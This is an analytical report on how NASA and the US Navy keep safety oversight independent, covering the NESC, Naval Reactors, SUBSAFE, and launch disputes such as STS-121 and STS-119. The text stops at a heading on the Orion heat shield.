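The leader writes a plan and a schedule, briefs the project, and runs whatever tests and analysis the problem needs. As it works, the team brings its findings to the review board for criticism, and it must also look for dissenting opinions and record in its report how it dealt with them. At the end, the leader briefs the project again and writes a full report. Roe insisted on written reports because he wanted to end what he called "PowerPoint engineering", the habit that had left the size of Columbia's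 foam in the bottom line of a slide.

The review board must approve a report before the NESC releases it to whoever requested the work. Under the 2003 plan, results also went to the Chief Engineer and the head of safety, so a project team could not keep unwelcome results to itself.

### Three panels on Discovery's wing

In 2007 the NESC and the shuttle programme disagreed about the front edge of Discovery's wings, the part that foam had broken on Columbia. The edge was made of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant material coated with silicon carbide. On three panels the coating was no longer sticking properly to the carbon underneath. If it came off, hot gas could burn through the wing during re-entry.

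The engineers responsible for the panels thought they knew the cause. In August, relying on test data and past experience, they and the orbiter project concluded that Discovery could fly as it was. The NESC had also analysed the data and found that it did not support the presumed cause. Spaceflight Now reported that the NESC therefore thought engineers could not predict how the damage would develop or say accurately how dangerous it was.

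The NESC recommended replacing all three panels. Bergin explained in *NASA reviewing showstopper for STS-120* that technicians could not do this at the launch pad, so the shuttle would have to roll back. That meant a long delay to the launch planned for 23 October.

Wayne Hale, who had tried to get pictures of Columbia's wing in 2003, was by then managing the shuttle programme. But he intended to recommend launching, according to *NASA Aims for Oct. 23 Shuttle Launch*, because he considered the defects too small to let hot gas through.

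NASA had just split its flight readiness review into two meetings, one for the programme and one for headquarters. According to CBS, the split was meant to make it easier for engineers and mid-level managers to express their views. At the programme's meeting on 10 October, the project's engineers recommended an on-time launch despite the NESC's concern. The headquarters meeting took up the disagreement the following week. Two NESC engineers had dissented through the Chief Engineer, but their case was weakened when it emerged that the NESC's thermography, which inspects material through its heat patterns, had used data from a different shuttle, Endeavour (Bergin, 2007, *FRR approve October 23 launch date for STS-120*).

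After a long discussion, the members of the review board gave their opinions, and most seemed to favour flying, according to NASASpaceflight's *STS-120 countdown begins* (2007). NASA kept the launch date. Discovery launched and landed on time, according to NASA's *STS-120* (2007).

Discovery's safe landing does not settle who was right. The project expected the panels to hold, and they did, but the NESC claimed that nobody understood the defect well enough to know whether they would hold. One successful flight cannot refute that claim. Shuttles had also landed safely after losing foam before the Columbia accident. The objection about Endeavour's data is fair, but it probably bears more on the condition of Discovery's panels than on whether the project had found the cause of the defect.

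Still, this was a great improvement on 2003, because the concern was not filtered out before it reached the senior managers. They heard it before launch from engineers who had done their own analysis and proposed a remedy. The managers had the NESC's evidence and decided to fly anyway, which they were entitled to do.

### The power to stop work

The NESC began with more power than it has now. Under the 2003 plan, it could set conditions that a project had to meet before passing a milestone, and the project could not remove them without the NESC's agreement. For a critical safety problem, it could issue a "Stop Work" notice, which stayed in force until the programme's own review board was satisfied and the NESC's member agreed.

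Roe told reporters in 2004, "We have the authority to constrain a milestone or stop a flight." One of the NESC's first four assessments concerned the X-43A, an experimental hypersonic aircraft. The NESC held the flight until the project had properly dealt with one team member's dissent about the aerodynamics.

NASA's more recent directive contains no such power. It gives the NESC six duties, including assessments, trend analysis and help with accident investigations, and none involves halting anything. The omission looks deliberate, or at least meaningful, because the same directive refers to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory director's "full authority to stop any unsafe activity" involving the laboratory's staff or NASA's facilities. It is unclear when the NESC lost its power, or whether NASA formally withdrew it.

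NESC findings are advisory, so they change a decision only if someone else acts on them. A technical authority can cite a finding when refusing a waiver, or a project manager can accept it without objecting.

### Should the analysts have a veto?

Wilson's account of the early years gives the best argument for separating analysis from veto power. Programmes feared that the NESC would slow them down, and its staff "had to elbow our way to the table". They gained acceptance by bringing ideas that programmes could use, and two decades later programmes were inviting them in. Those invitations matter because the NESC depends on seeing problems early. If any conversation could lead the NESC to stop a launch, project engineers would have a reason to tell it less, and structural secrecy would return.

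Much of the NESC's work is also useful without a veto over flights. Between 2020 and 2023, an NESC team studied pressure vessels with a metal liner inside a composite wrapping. Manufacturers pressurise a new vessel far enough to leave the liner's inner surface in compression, which should make it less vulnerable to later stresses. Engineers had been calculating crack growth in this first cycle separately from growth in later cycles. The team found that this method overestimated how long the vessels would last. Cracks stayed open even under compression, so each later cycle did more damage than the calculations allowed for. The team supplied corrections for the software that engineers use to predict crack growth. Wilson ranked this among the NESC's three most important assessments.

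A veto could also distort the analysis. An engineer who has stopped a launch has a reputation to defend when new data arrive. Engineers may also hesitate to report a doubt if they know it will stop a launch. NASA's technical authorities already make these rulings, and a second office with the same power could give projects conflicting answers, as happened under the old warrants.

The same history also supports a case against the NESC. If it depends on being useful to programmes, it has a reason to prefer findings that they will welcome. Wilson has acknowledged that it is difficult to keep close ties and remain independent, though he thinks the NESC has found a balance. He also gives priority to projects in their flight phase, which makes sense when money is short, but by then a remedy may be expensive. The concerns about Discovery's panels, for example, would have been easier to argue before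 the shuttle reached the pad.

Separating the two jobs also means that the person with the veto has to understand someone else's evidence. A finding can lose its caveats each time it is passed on, as happened during Columbia's flight. NASA reduces this risk by placing the NESC under the Chief Engineer, who also heads the engineering line of technical authority. The route from a test result to someone who can refuse a waiver is therefore short, but it depends heavily on one official.

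NASA is probably right to keep the NESC separate from the technical authorities, because the NESC's analysts need the projects' cooperation and the technical authorities already hold the power to refuse. The arrangement would be safer if anyone who rejected an NESC recommendation had to state in writing which finding they disputed and why. An organisation that copied the NESC without the technical authorities would get better evidence than Columbia's managers had, but its own managers could still disregard it.

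## How does the US Navy keep reactor and submarine safety independent?

The US Navy uses different arrangements for nuclear reactor safety and for flooding. A single office, Naval Reactors, controls every naval reactor from design to disposal, and the rest of the Navy cannot easily overrule it. The SUBSAFE programme certifies that submarines can keep water out and recover if some gets in. It divides power among three offices, any of which can hold up a submarine's certification. Only SUBSAFE is a separate safety line, although people often describe both arrangements that way. Naval Reactors keeps its safety staff in the same office as its designers, under the same boss.

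### Rickover's office

In 1946 a small group of naval officers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory began working out how to drive a submarine with a nuclear reactor. Hyman Rickover, a captain who seemed near retirement, led them. Krahn, in *Naval Reactors (NR)*, recounts that they had a prototype running within seven years. Rickover ran the resulting organisation for 34 years while holding posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency.

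Rickover interviewed everyone who joined his office. He also opposed the Navy's practice of moving officers every three or four years, because he thought nobody could master a nuclear job in that time. He won longer postings for his engineers, but these ruined their chances of promotion, and some resigned from the Navy to stay with him as civilians. Their move to civilian jobs probably made the office much more independent, because engineers outside the promotion system had less to fear from an admiral whose ship they were delaying.

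After Rickover, the office needed protection that did not depend on one man. President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 on 1 February 1982 (Reagan Library, 1982). Under the order, one person directs the programme in both the Navy and the Department of Energy for a term of eight years. The director must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion, and the two departments need the President's approval to appoint them. In 2003 the director was a four-star admiral, the Navy's highest peacetime rank.

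The director's term is eight years, but the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy can end it early or extend it, only if both agree. The Columbia board was therefore not quite right to describe eight years as the minimum. A Navy Secretary who is angry about a delayed aircraft carrier can't remove the director without persuading the Secretary of Energy, who isn't responsible for carriers.

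A president can cancel an executive order, so Congress wrote this order into law in 1984 and again in 1999. In December 2025, Congress moved the provision to the part of the US Code on the armed forces. CounselStack's reprint of the order there has the same eight-year term.

The director also has two reporting lines. In the Navy, the office belongs to the Naval Sea Systems Command, which designs, buys and maintains ships, but the director also reports to the Chief of Naval Operations and can go directly to the Secretary of the Navy. In the Department of Energy, according to OpenJurist's *50 USC 2406*, the director reports through the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration and has direct access to the Secretary of Energy. This access means that officials in between cannot block a warning they disagree with.

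### How news reaches the director

Much of the public detail about the office's daily work comes from the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange, which NASA began in August 2002 to learn from the submarine service. NASA finished the first volume, on SUBSAFE, in December 2002. Forty Navy staff visited Kennedy Space Center in the week of 13 January 2003, when Columbia launched on its final flight, and saw the shuttle up close. NASA suspended the exchange after the Columbia accident and resumed it in April.

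The second volume, by NASA (2003), covers Naval Reactors. It relies largely on briefings, the most detailed of which were held on two days, and a senior Naval Reactors official checked the description for accuracy. It is therefore good evidence of how the office intends to work, but weaker evidence of how it behaves under strain.

Headquarters had about 380 people in 2003, of whom 300 were engineers. Another 240 worked in field offices at the laboratories, shipyards and other sites. A shipyard office might have 6 to 20 people, led by a senior person from headquarters who often returned to a top post there. This gives the resident representatives a reason to care more about what headquarters thinks of them than what the shipyard thinks. They watch work on all three daily shifts, usually unannounced, and can stop an unsafe operation. If one of them shuts down a training reactor over a safety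 problem, it cannot restart without the director's agreement.

The director hears from a large number of people directly:

- The heads of the field offices and of the main contractors each speak to the director in private at least every two weeks, and also write every two weeks.
- Many of the contractors' next-level managers write every four weeks.
- The captain of a nuclear-powered ship writes every quarter, or every month while the ship is in maintenance.

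About 40 people report directly to the director, so a deputy who wanted to soften bad news would have to know who else was writing about it. The contractors' managers and the field staff must also discuss each issue with the headquarters staff responsible for it, so the letters do not bypass the ordinary engineers.

The Navy has a set process for raising disagreements. When a laboratory recommends a change to a pump, for example, its engineers must form their view without first finding out what headquarters wants, and they must include any dissenting opinion along with the reasons for not following it. The headquarters engineer responsible for pumps then writes a reply and lists the colleagues who must concur. Anyone who gets a copy can point out that someone is missing from the list. The director gets a pink copy as soon as the letter is written and can put the letter on hold.

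Each colleague then asks whether the action is right in their own field and overall. If two engineers cannot agree, their section heads try to settle it. If that fails, whoever still objects writes a dissent, and the director hears both sides and either decides or orders more analysis.

This has an advantage over NASA's formal dissent process, which an objector has to request. At Naval Reactors, an engineer on the list only has to withhold a signature, and the disagreement is escalated automatically. The office also conducts all official business by letter and allows no action by email. Rodney Rocha wrote an email about Columbia's wing but never sent it. At Naval Reactors, raising that concern in writing would have been an ordinary part of his job.

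Admiral Frank Bowman, then the director, said he was uncomfortable if he heard no differing opinions on an important decision. Managers were supposed to have someone examine a proposal critically even when everybody liked it. It is hard to tell from outside how well this worked, because an organisation that expects dissent can also get polite, minor dissent that changes nothing, and NASA's study does not count how often written objections succeeded.

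Ships and sites must also report to the office any departure from normal operation, however small, including mistakes in training. In 1991 GAO read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 reports from the programme's nine land-based prototype reactors. It found blown fuses, loose wires and procedural slips, and judged the events typically insignificant. Requiring reports of such small events is sensible because nobody has to decide whether a problem is serious enough to mention, and people filter out a good deal of information when they make that decision.

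### A safety section without a veto

The Reactor Safety and Analysis section in this office has no special veto over the designers, and its head is one of 25 section heads. The section reviews proposals and concurs or objects as the other sections do, and it also analyzes how an accident would affect the public. If it loses an argument with the pump engineers, it can send a written dissent to the director, just as they could if they lost.

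The engineer who proposes an action remains responsible for its safety, even if others have reviewed it. NASA concluded that Naval Reactors had built safety into its engineering so thoroughly that it did not need a separate safety office. Bowman called this the desired state of an organisation.

The head of the safety section isn't responsible for delivering any pump or valve, so he has less reason to trade a requirement against its cost. But the project officers, who are responsible for schedule and cost, work in the same office and report to the same director. To compare the two organisations, NASA drew up a scale of independence from 0 to 5 and rated the reactor safety director at 2, the level for reviewers who report their findings to the top of the programme they review. SUBSAFE's auditors got a 3 because they report their findings to somebody above the programme.

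NASA judged that Naval Reactors was organised more like the space shuttle programme than like SUBSAFE. In both programmes, internal management settled most technical disputes. This makes it harder to explain the Columbia accident by organisational structure alone.

Three differences seem to matter more than the organization chart. One is the director of Naval Reactors, who must be technically qualified and normally stays for eight years, and so will still be accountable when the effects of today's compromises appear. The director's success also does not depend on when any one ship sails, whereas the shuttle's managers had a launch schedule to meet and no such protection.

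Naval Reactors also writes requirements that people can meet. The shuttle programme set goals, expected to miss some of them, and used waivers for those it missed, so it had many waivers. In the Navy's reactor and submarine programmes, waivers are exceptions, so an engineer can give each request proper attention and refuse it without stopping the whole project.

The last is the machine itself. Naval reactors regulate themselves to a large extent, have wide safety margins and give their operators time to respond. A shuttle can fail in seconds. A wrong decision about a reactor is therefore more likely to show up as a small problem first, and the office's good record owes something to this as well as to its management. (Its engineers did choose the margins, of course.)

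The office's independence is therefore from the fleet, which does not set Naval Reactors' requirements and is not under its command. A captain under orders to sail cannot declare his own crew fit. Before a new reactor starts up for the first time, a headquarters team examines the crew, and the director personally gives permission. Every year a board tests each ship's engineering department to the director's standards and sends its results to the ship's command and to Naval Reactors at the same time.

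At the laboratories, at least, the operators also worked for a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they earned nothing extra by finishing early.

There is much less separation within Naval Reactors itself. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Office of Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* listed among the office's functions both designing reactors and "prescribing and enforcing" the safety standards for them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian power stations, reviews new naval designs, and GAO occasionally reviews the office. That leaves few people who might notice a mistaken belief shared by the whole office, though many might notice one engineer's error.

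### Thresher

The submarine USS Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive off the north-eastern US coast, with 129 people aboard. The *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), by the officer responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements, gave Congress the Navy's reconstruction of the sinking, though the exact cause remains unknown.

Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the condition that the testing not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent of the tested joints, or about 20, were substandard. If the untested joints were similar, the submarine went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints.

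The Navy believes that at least one joint gave way and flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment they needed to stop the water. Salt spray shorted the electrical systems, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air probably froze and blocked the pipes.

The warning in this case was that one in seven of the tested joints had failed. That was a strong reason to test the other 2,855, but nobody did. Before the results came in, the number of joints to test had already been set based on the schedule. An engineer with authority over the requirements and no responsibility for the delivery date could have insisted on testing the rest.

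The Navy set up SUBSAFE in June 1963, less than two months after the submarine USS Thresher sank, and issued its certification rules that December. The programme deliberately covers only keeping water out and getting back to the surface, and leaves fire, weapons and the reactor to others. Each piece of work within its boundary needs "objective quality evidence", such as a weld record or a signed test form. Without this evidence the Navy cannot certify the submarine, however good the work was.

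### When the three offices disagree

SUBSAFE's power is divided among these offices at the Naval Sea Systems Command:

- Programme managers control the cost, schedule and performance of the submarines assigned to them. They have to comply with the technical requirements but do not own them.
- The technical authority, which is the ship design directorate, sets the requirements and decides on waivers. It issues warrants to named engineers for particular subjects. NASA's own short-lived warrants looked much the same.
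- The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office runs the programme and audits everyone who does SUBSAFE work, including shipyards and headquarters.

NASA (2002, vol. 1) noted that programme managers could not adjust or waive a SUBSAFE requirement by themselves. They could choose among solutions that the technical authority had already found acceptable, which let them pick the cheapest safe option without deciding what counted as safe.

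Suppose a submarine is nearing the end of a major overhaul and the shipyard cannot find the test record for one pipe joint. The yard's foreman remembers the test and is sure the joint passed. Retesting it would require removing equipment and take three weeks.

The foreman's memory is not objective quality evidence, so the joint does not comply. The programme manager can pay for the retest or ask for a waiver. A waiver request goes to the engineer who holds the warrant for that subject, and she has to identify the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. She must discuss it with the programme manager and the quality assurance office, but the decision is hers, and in this case she refuses the waiver.

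The programme manager can then escalate the dispute. His directorate meets with the ship design directorate, and if they cannot settle it, the commander of the Naval Sea Systems Command decides. For a submarine under construction, an Assistant Secretary of the Navy makes the final decision instead. These officials can overrule the technical authority, but NASA reported that the vast majority of disputes never reached them.

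Even with the waiver, the programme manager has to present the whole certification package to a senior official before sea trials, with the other two offices present and in agreement. Any of the three can stop the process until the issue is "satisfactorily resolved", in Sullivan's words. The quality assurance office could still object that the waiver lacked proper paperwork, or that the missing record was one of many. The programme manager therefore has to satisfy that office on compliance and the warrant holder on engineering. After the trials, the submarine goes through another review before it may operate without restrictions.

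| | Naval Reactors | SUBSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Sets requirements | Engineers in the office | Ship design directorate |
| Manages cost and schedule | Project officers in the same office | Programme managers |
| Checks compliance | Field offices and the engineers who own the requirements | Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office |
| Settles disputes | The director | Commander of the Naval Sea Systems Command (overhauls) or an Assistant Secretary of the Navy (new submarines) |

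The separation is less complete than it looks in the table. The official who certifies an overhauled submarine, the Deputy Commander for Undersea Warfare, is also in charge of the managers who ran the overhaul. The quality assurance office belongs to the same directorate. In late 2002 the overlap was greater. One admiral, Phil Davis, held both the deputy commander's post, under its earlier name, and the post responsible for building new submarines. NASA had drawn the auditors' reporting line as independent of new construction, but for a time both lines led to Davis. By February 2003 the Navy had given the two jobs to different people.

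The technical authority did not have this problem because it was a separate directorate with its own admiral. This part of SUBSAFE is the closest to what the Columbia board recommended for NASA.

Dividing power has a drawback, which NASA pointed out when it considered copying the arrangement. Each added veto reduces the programme manager's authority and, with it, their accountability. Responsibility for safety then moves up to whoever can settle the dispute, which in the example is a commander who has never seen the joint.

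### The safety records

The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the 40 years after it set up SUBSAFE, it lost one, the uncertified USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men. According to Sullivan, the Navy had never lost a certified submarine.

The drop is impressive under almost any reading, but SUBSAFE does not account for all of it. The earlier period includes the primitive submarines of the First World War, and after the loss of Thresher the Navy changed its designs, training and operating procedures as well as its certification. The loss of Scorpion, which was not certified, is a poor test of SUBSAFE because, in Sullivan's account, the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented.

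Another problem is that the quality assurance office, now one of SUBSAFE's three parts, became an independent organisation only in September 1985. For its first 22 years SUBSAFE had audits but no independent auditor, and it lost no certified submarine in those years either.

The events around 1985 are more informative than the count of sinkings. The Navy had ordered a review of the programme in 1984. The new office's audits then found discrepancies, and several SUBSAFE components failed or caused incidents. Between 1986 and 1988, partly prompted by the loss of Challenger, a group of senior engineers examined the submarine facilities. They found complacency "fostered by past success", a lax attitude to parts of the submarines' configuration, and standards that people had begun to treat as goals. The Columbia board later found similar problems at NASA, but the Navy found its problems through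 its own audits, before it lost a ship.

Naval Reactors counts its experience in reactor-years, each of which is one reactor in service for one year. By 2003 it had more than 5,400 of them, with 210 nuclear-powered ships, 128 million miles travelled and no reactor accident. The Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* extends the claim to more than 75 years. It adds that no release of radioactivity has harmed people or the environment, and that nobody in the programme has received more than 5 rem of radiation in a year since 1968. (Five rem became the federal limit in 1994.)

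These are the programme's own figures, but outsiders have checked some of the work behind them. In the early 1990s, GAO spent 14 months reviewing the laboratories and prototype sites, with full access to people and records, and reported no significant deficiencies.

However, "no reactor accident" is a narrow claim. It doesn't cover the sinkings of Thresher and Scorpion, which were both nuclear-powered but are correctly not recorded as reactor accidents. Thresher's reactor shut down when the submarine's electrical systems failed. That counts as safe behaviour in a reactor, but it left the submarine without the power to drive itself to the surface. An office can meet its own definition of safety even when the crew dies, which is one reason the Navy needed a programme for the rest of the submarine.

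### Hampton and Charleston

The two best-known cases of dishonesty in the Navy's nuclear programme happened at the lowest level of the organisation, below the people who write the letters and dissents.

In 2007 the Navy removed the commander of the submarine USS Hampton. For weeks, sailors had skipped required checks on the chemistry of the reactor's cooling water, then falsified the records to hide it. An inspection uncovered this. The Navy said the reactor had not been in danger.

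The many reporting lines to the director were of little use on Hampton, because the captain's letter, the ship's incident reports and the shipboard logs all depended on what the crew wrote down, and the crew had made false entries. No manager filtered out the true information, because it never entered the system. The only remedy for this is to have somebody compare the records with other evidence, as inspectors eventually did. Strictness may even have contributed, since a sailor who must report and explain every missed check has a reason to record one that never happened.

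The cheating at Charleston, South Carolina, reflects worse on Naval Reactors because it happened at one of the programme's own training sites. In 2014 the Navy disclosed that senior enlisted sailors there had been sharing answers to a qualification exam for supervisors. It later concluded that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years and expelled at least 34 people.

The office depends on the quality of its people, but headquarters cannot watch every operator, so it relies on exam results to judge who is competent. For seven years at Charleston, some of those results were worthless, though they would have looked good to anyone who read them. Neither the resident representatives nor the regular audits of training sites stopped the problem. The office's independence from the fleet did not help either, because the fleet was not involved.

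The cheating ended when a sailor who had been offered the answers reported the offer. The report reached the top of the programme, and the director, Admiral John Richardson, announced the investigation in public. The reporting line worked once someone used it, but it could not alert him earlier because the others who knew had kept quiet.

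## What happened when NASA's technical authorities objected?

The technical authorities' objections reached the people in charge, who accepted some and overruled others. In 2006 NASA's Administrator launched a space shuttle although the Chief Engineer and the safety chief had voted against it. In 2009 engineers and safety staff refused to approve another launch, and managers delayed it until they had better evidence. In two later disputes, over the heat shield of the Orion capsule and the crew of Boeing's Starliner, it is less clear who objected and what power they had.

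All four disputes became public, so they don't show how many engineers had doubts and kept quiet. Nobody died on any of these flights, but it is unclear how much of that was luck.

| Flight | Problem | Who objected | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-121 (2006) | Foam that could break off the fuel tank | Chief Engineer and safety chief | Administrator, who chose to launch | Foam came off but did no significant damage |
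| STS-119 (2009) | Cracked hydrogen valves | Engineering, safety and some centre directors | Flight readiness review, which chose to wait | Flew about a month late |
| Artemis II (2026) | Heat shield of a type that had lost chunks on its last flight | Outside critics and, at first, two members of a review team | NASA's leaders, who changed the re-entry path | Crew returned safely |
| Starliner (2024) | Failed thrusters | NASA and Boeing staff disagreed among themselves | NASA's leaders, who kept the crew off the capsule | Capsule returned empty |

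### STS-121: foam on the ice frost ramps

The first shuttle flight after Columbia, in July 2005, also lost a large piece of foam, weighing about a pound, from a long wind deflector on the external tank. NASA removed the deflectors, which left the ice frost ramps as the most worrying foam on the tank. These were lumps of insulation over the metal brackets that held pipes and a cable tray to the outside of the tank. Bare brackets would collect ice when the tank was full of very cold fuel, and falling ice could also damage the shuttle.

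Engineers who cut up one tank found cracks under the ramps, where thick foam sat on top of other foam. They could not work out when a crack would cause a piece of foam to break off, or why the ramps had not already lost bigger pieces. A design with less foam did worse in the wind tunnel than the original. Michael Griffin, the Administrator, and Wayne Hale, who now managed the shuttle programme, therefore decided to fly the original ramps until engineers had a better design.

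The largest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed about 0.09 pounds, and models suggested that pieces of 0.2 pounds were possible. Bergin (2006), in *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread*, reported that a safety panel at Marshall Space Flight Center had a more basic objection to the 0.08-pound limit that Lockheed Martin, which built the tank, was using to judge foam losses. The panel pointed out that this limit was based on what the manufacturing process could achieve, not on what the shuttle could survive, so a tank could meet all its requirements and still destroy the shuttle. The panel believed the safe figure was nearer 0.004 pounds, though nobody had fully defined it.

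After a review in May, Hale gave reporters risk estimates from 1 in 75 on the worst assumptions to about 1 in 400 on better ones. He considered this consistent with the risk of the shuttle as a whole, which he put at about 1 in 100, according to Spaceflight Now. On the worst assumptions, however, the estimated risk from this one kind of foam was higher than his figure for the entire shuttle.

NASA's engineers classified the risk from ramp foam as "probable/catastrophic", meaning they expected it to cause a disaster at some point in about 100 flights. No shuttle had ever flown with a system in this formally unacceptable category, according to *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006).

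Griffin rejected the label. The shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps and they had caused neither of its two losses, so he did not believe that a disaster was probable in its 16 remaining flights. By a rough calculation from Hale's numbers, even at the worst estimate of 1 in 75 per flight, the shuttle had about a 22 percent chance of completing 114 flights without the ramps causing a loss, so its record was weak evidence against that estimate. Over 16 flights, the chance of a disaster is only 19 percent at 1 in 75 and 4 percent at 1 in 400. Over 100 flights, it is 74 percent at the worst estimate. Griffin and the engineers could therefore both be right, because they disagreed partly about how many flights to count.

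The flight readiness review, the last big meeting before a launch, took place on 16 and 17 June 2006. All but two members of its board voted to fly. Chris Scolese, the Chief Engineer, wanted to repair the ramps first. Bryan O'Connor, who was still the safety chief and had deferred to the shuttle's managers in 2003, also opposed the launch. On the certificate of flight readiness, both men crossed out the sections saying they concurred and wrote in their objections by hand, according to Fox News' *NASA Safety Chief Comes Out Against Discovery Launch*.

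They also wrote that they did not object to the launch going ahead, which confused nearly everyone. O'Connor explained that he thought the risk was "just barely" unacceptable. He believed the programme should not accept such a risk on its own but the Administrator could, so he voted no to make sure the Administrator made the decision. Hale had put the ramps at the top of his risk chart for the same reason. Normally an objection would have led to a second review at a higher level, but Griffin had attended this one and accepted the risk there, so O'Connor saw no point in appealing.

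Both objectors also distinguished between losing the shuttle and losing its crew. Falling foam would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit. The danger would come at re-entry, and before that the astronauts would inspect the heat shield. If they found a hole they could not repair, they could take refuge on the International Space Station. In SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006), Hale says the station's supplies would have lasted about 82 days with the shuttle's crew aboard. NASA would have called for a rescue by the tenth day of the flight, and the shuttle Atlantis could have launched about 41 days after that, with roughly a month to spare. Griffin said that without the station he would have had to think harder about the decision.

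The plan's weakness was that Atlantis would have used the same kind of ramps, so any rescue would have meant launching a second crew with a design that had just proved dangerous. O'Connor acknowledged that there would be no time to change the design and that the decision would be hard. The refuge was still much better than anything Columbia's crew had, but Griffin understated the plan's weakness when he called the risk "programmatic" and denied that he was risking the crew.

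Griffin also argued from the schedule, which the two objectors were not supposed to consider. The President's budget had no money for shuttles after 2010. If NASA waited, it might have to fly six missions in the last year to finish the station, and Griffin thought that rush would be more dangerous than the foam. This is a sensible argument that an engineer who judges one flight at a time will not make, but it can also justify almost any launch, because there is always a later schedule to protect.

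Griffin told reporters that his safety and engineering offices were obliged to tell him exactly what they thought, "but all of that is advice". An Administrator could treat a refused waiver as advice, but a project manager could not. The Marshall panel had written that the flight needed a waiver, but when a reporter asked, Bill Gerstenmaier, the head of space operations, agreed that the two men's statements did not involve one. STS-121 therefore tested NASA's willingness to hear dissent more than anyone's power to refuse.

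Discovery launched in early July. Foam from an area about 12 by 14 inches peeled off in front of an ice frost ramp, broke into pieces, and did no harm. It came off after the shuttle had climbed above the thicker part of the atmosphere, so the air was too thin to slow the foam and throw it into the shuttle's path. Harwood (2006) reported in *No damage found during heat shield inspections* that early inspections showed no significant damage to the heat shield. The loss was below the limit of 0.25 pounds for that part of the tank, according to NASA (2016), though the Marshall panel would presumably have asked what that limit was based on.

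The flight's outcome could hardly have shown who was right, because even if the worst estimate was correct, 74 flights out of 75 would have ended well. NASA's decision process is easier to judge. The objectors stated their case, and the person who overruled them gave his reasons in public and could not later claim that he hadn't been warned.

### STS-119: three reviews of a broken valve

On 14 November 2008, as the shuttle Endeavour climbed to orbit, flight controllers noticed an unexpected rise in the flow of hydrogen from one of its engines. The hydrogen kept the fuel tank pressurized, and a valve that regulated its flow had broken. An X-ray in December showed that a fragment had snapped off the poppet, a tapered plug that moves up and down inside the valve. *Getting to "Yes"* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013), published in NASA's own magazine, describes what followed.

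The next shuttle to fly, Discovery on mission STS-119, had the same type of valve. A loose fragment could puncture a bend in the pipe just beyond the valve. Broken valves could also let too much hydrogen into the tank, which would then vent the excess, and the vented hydrogen might catch fire. The fire risk lasted for the first two minutes of flight, so the crew could not use the space station as a refuge this time.

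NASA had only 12 certified valves, and nobody had made new ones for years. It also wanted to launch before mid-March to avoid conflicting with a Russian flight to the station on 26 March.

At the first flight readiness review, on 3 February 2009, the engineers asked for more time. Steve Altemus, head of engineering at Johnson Space Center, said they did not understand the flow around the valve, so they could not estimate how likely a piece was to break off. Teams at three NASA sites began firing fragments at pipes, while others modelled the path a fragment would take.

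The second review, on 20 February, lasted nearly 14 hours. According to *STS-119* (Bergin, 2009), the shuttle programme wanted to accept the risk and fly with the valves already in Discovery. But the analysis was unfinished, and some entries in a chart of safety margins were marked "TBD" (to be determined). During the meeting, an engineer, Gene Grush, got a phone call from Stennis Space Center, where the test team had discovered that it had used the wrong material, so its fragments had been softer than the real ones. Grush had to tell more than a hundred people that the good results were no longer conservative.

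Towards the end of the review, Gerstenmaier, who chaired it, described what a delay would mean for the station and later shuttle flights. Some participants heard this as pressure to approve the launch, and others as useful context. He gave the groups 40 minutes to confer and then polled them. Engineering, safety and some of the centre directors voted against launching. Those directors' votes are encouraging, because they had their own stake in missions going ahead.

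No one was overruled this time. Gerstenmaier accepted the answer, and the engineers went back to work on the valves. They could find small cracks only by polishing a poppet, which made it unfit to fly. Charles Bryson, an engineer at Marshall, tried an eddy-current probe, which detects cracks by how they disturb electric currents in the metal. His colleagues had at first dismissed the method because the probe was too big for the valve, but it worked well enough for a team to refine it.

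The engineers had meanwhile replaced Discovery's valves with others that had flown less. *Shuttle meeting to review valve work and launch date* (Harwood, 2009) reported that one of the removed valves showed a sign of a crack when tested. One of the intended replacements did too, and the engineers swapped it for another.

The objectors had argued that NASA did not know enough about its valves, and the inspections proved them right. Russell's *Failure Analysis of Fractured Poppet from Space Shuttle Orbiter Flow Control Valve* reports cracks in 4 of the 13 poppets then in use and in 10 of 15 retired ones. The problem dated back to the start of the shuttle program. These findings support the refusal much better than any safe landing could. Discovery might still have flown safely in February, because shuttles had evidently been flying with cracked valves for years, and engineers concluded that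 the smallest detectable cracks would take several flights to break a piece off.

By early March, the estimated risk of venting hydrogen because of a broken poppet was 1 in 4,500, with a range from 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 41,000, according to *PRCB boosts FRR opportunity to approve March launch for STS-119* (Bergin, 2009). Tests had shown that a fragment weighing a quarter of a gram could punch through the pipe if it struck edge-on at 850 feet per second. The engineers still disagreed about whether to reinforce the pipe, and some wanted to wait for new valves. But new valves would not have solved the problem, since five unused poppets later cracked in ground tests.

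The third review approved the launch on 6 March, and Discovery flew on 15 March. *STS-119 FCV performance boosts flight rationale for STS-125* (Bergin, 2009) reports that engineers inspected the shuttle's three valves afterwards and found no cracks. The inspection directly tested the engineers' prediction, but only on three valves from one flight.

STS-119 is probably the best example of NASA's system working, and NASA has used it to promote the system. But the circumstances also made it easier to refuse. The broken valve was a physical object that anyone could look at, many people objected together, and waiting delayed the launch by about a month. It would be harder for an engineer to object alone, over a vaguer worry, to a launch that would slip by a year. If that engineer decided to say nothing, the case would go unreported.

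### The Orion heat shield

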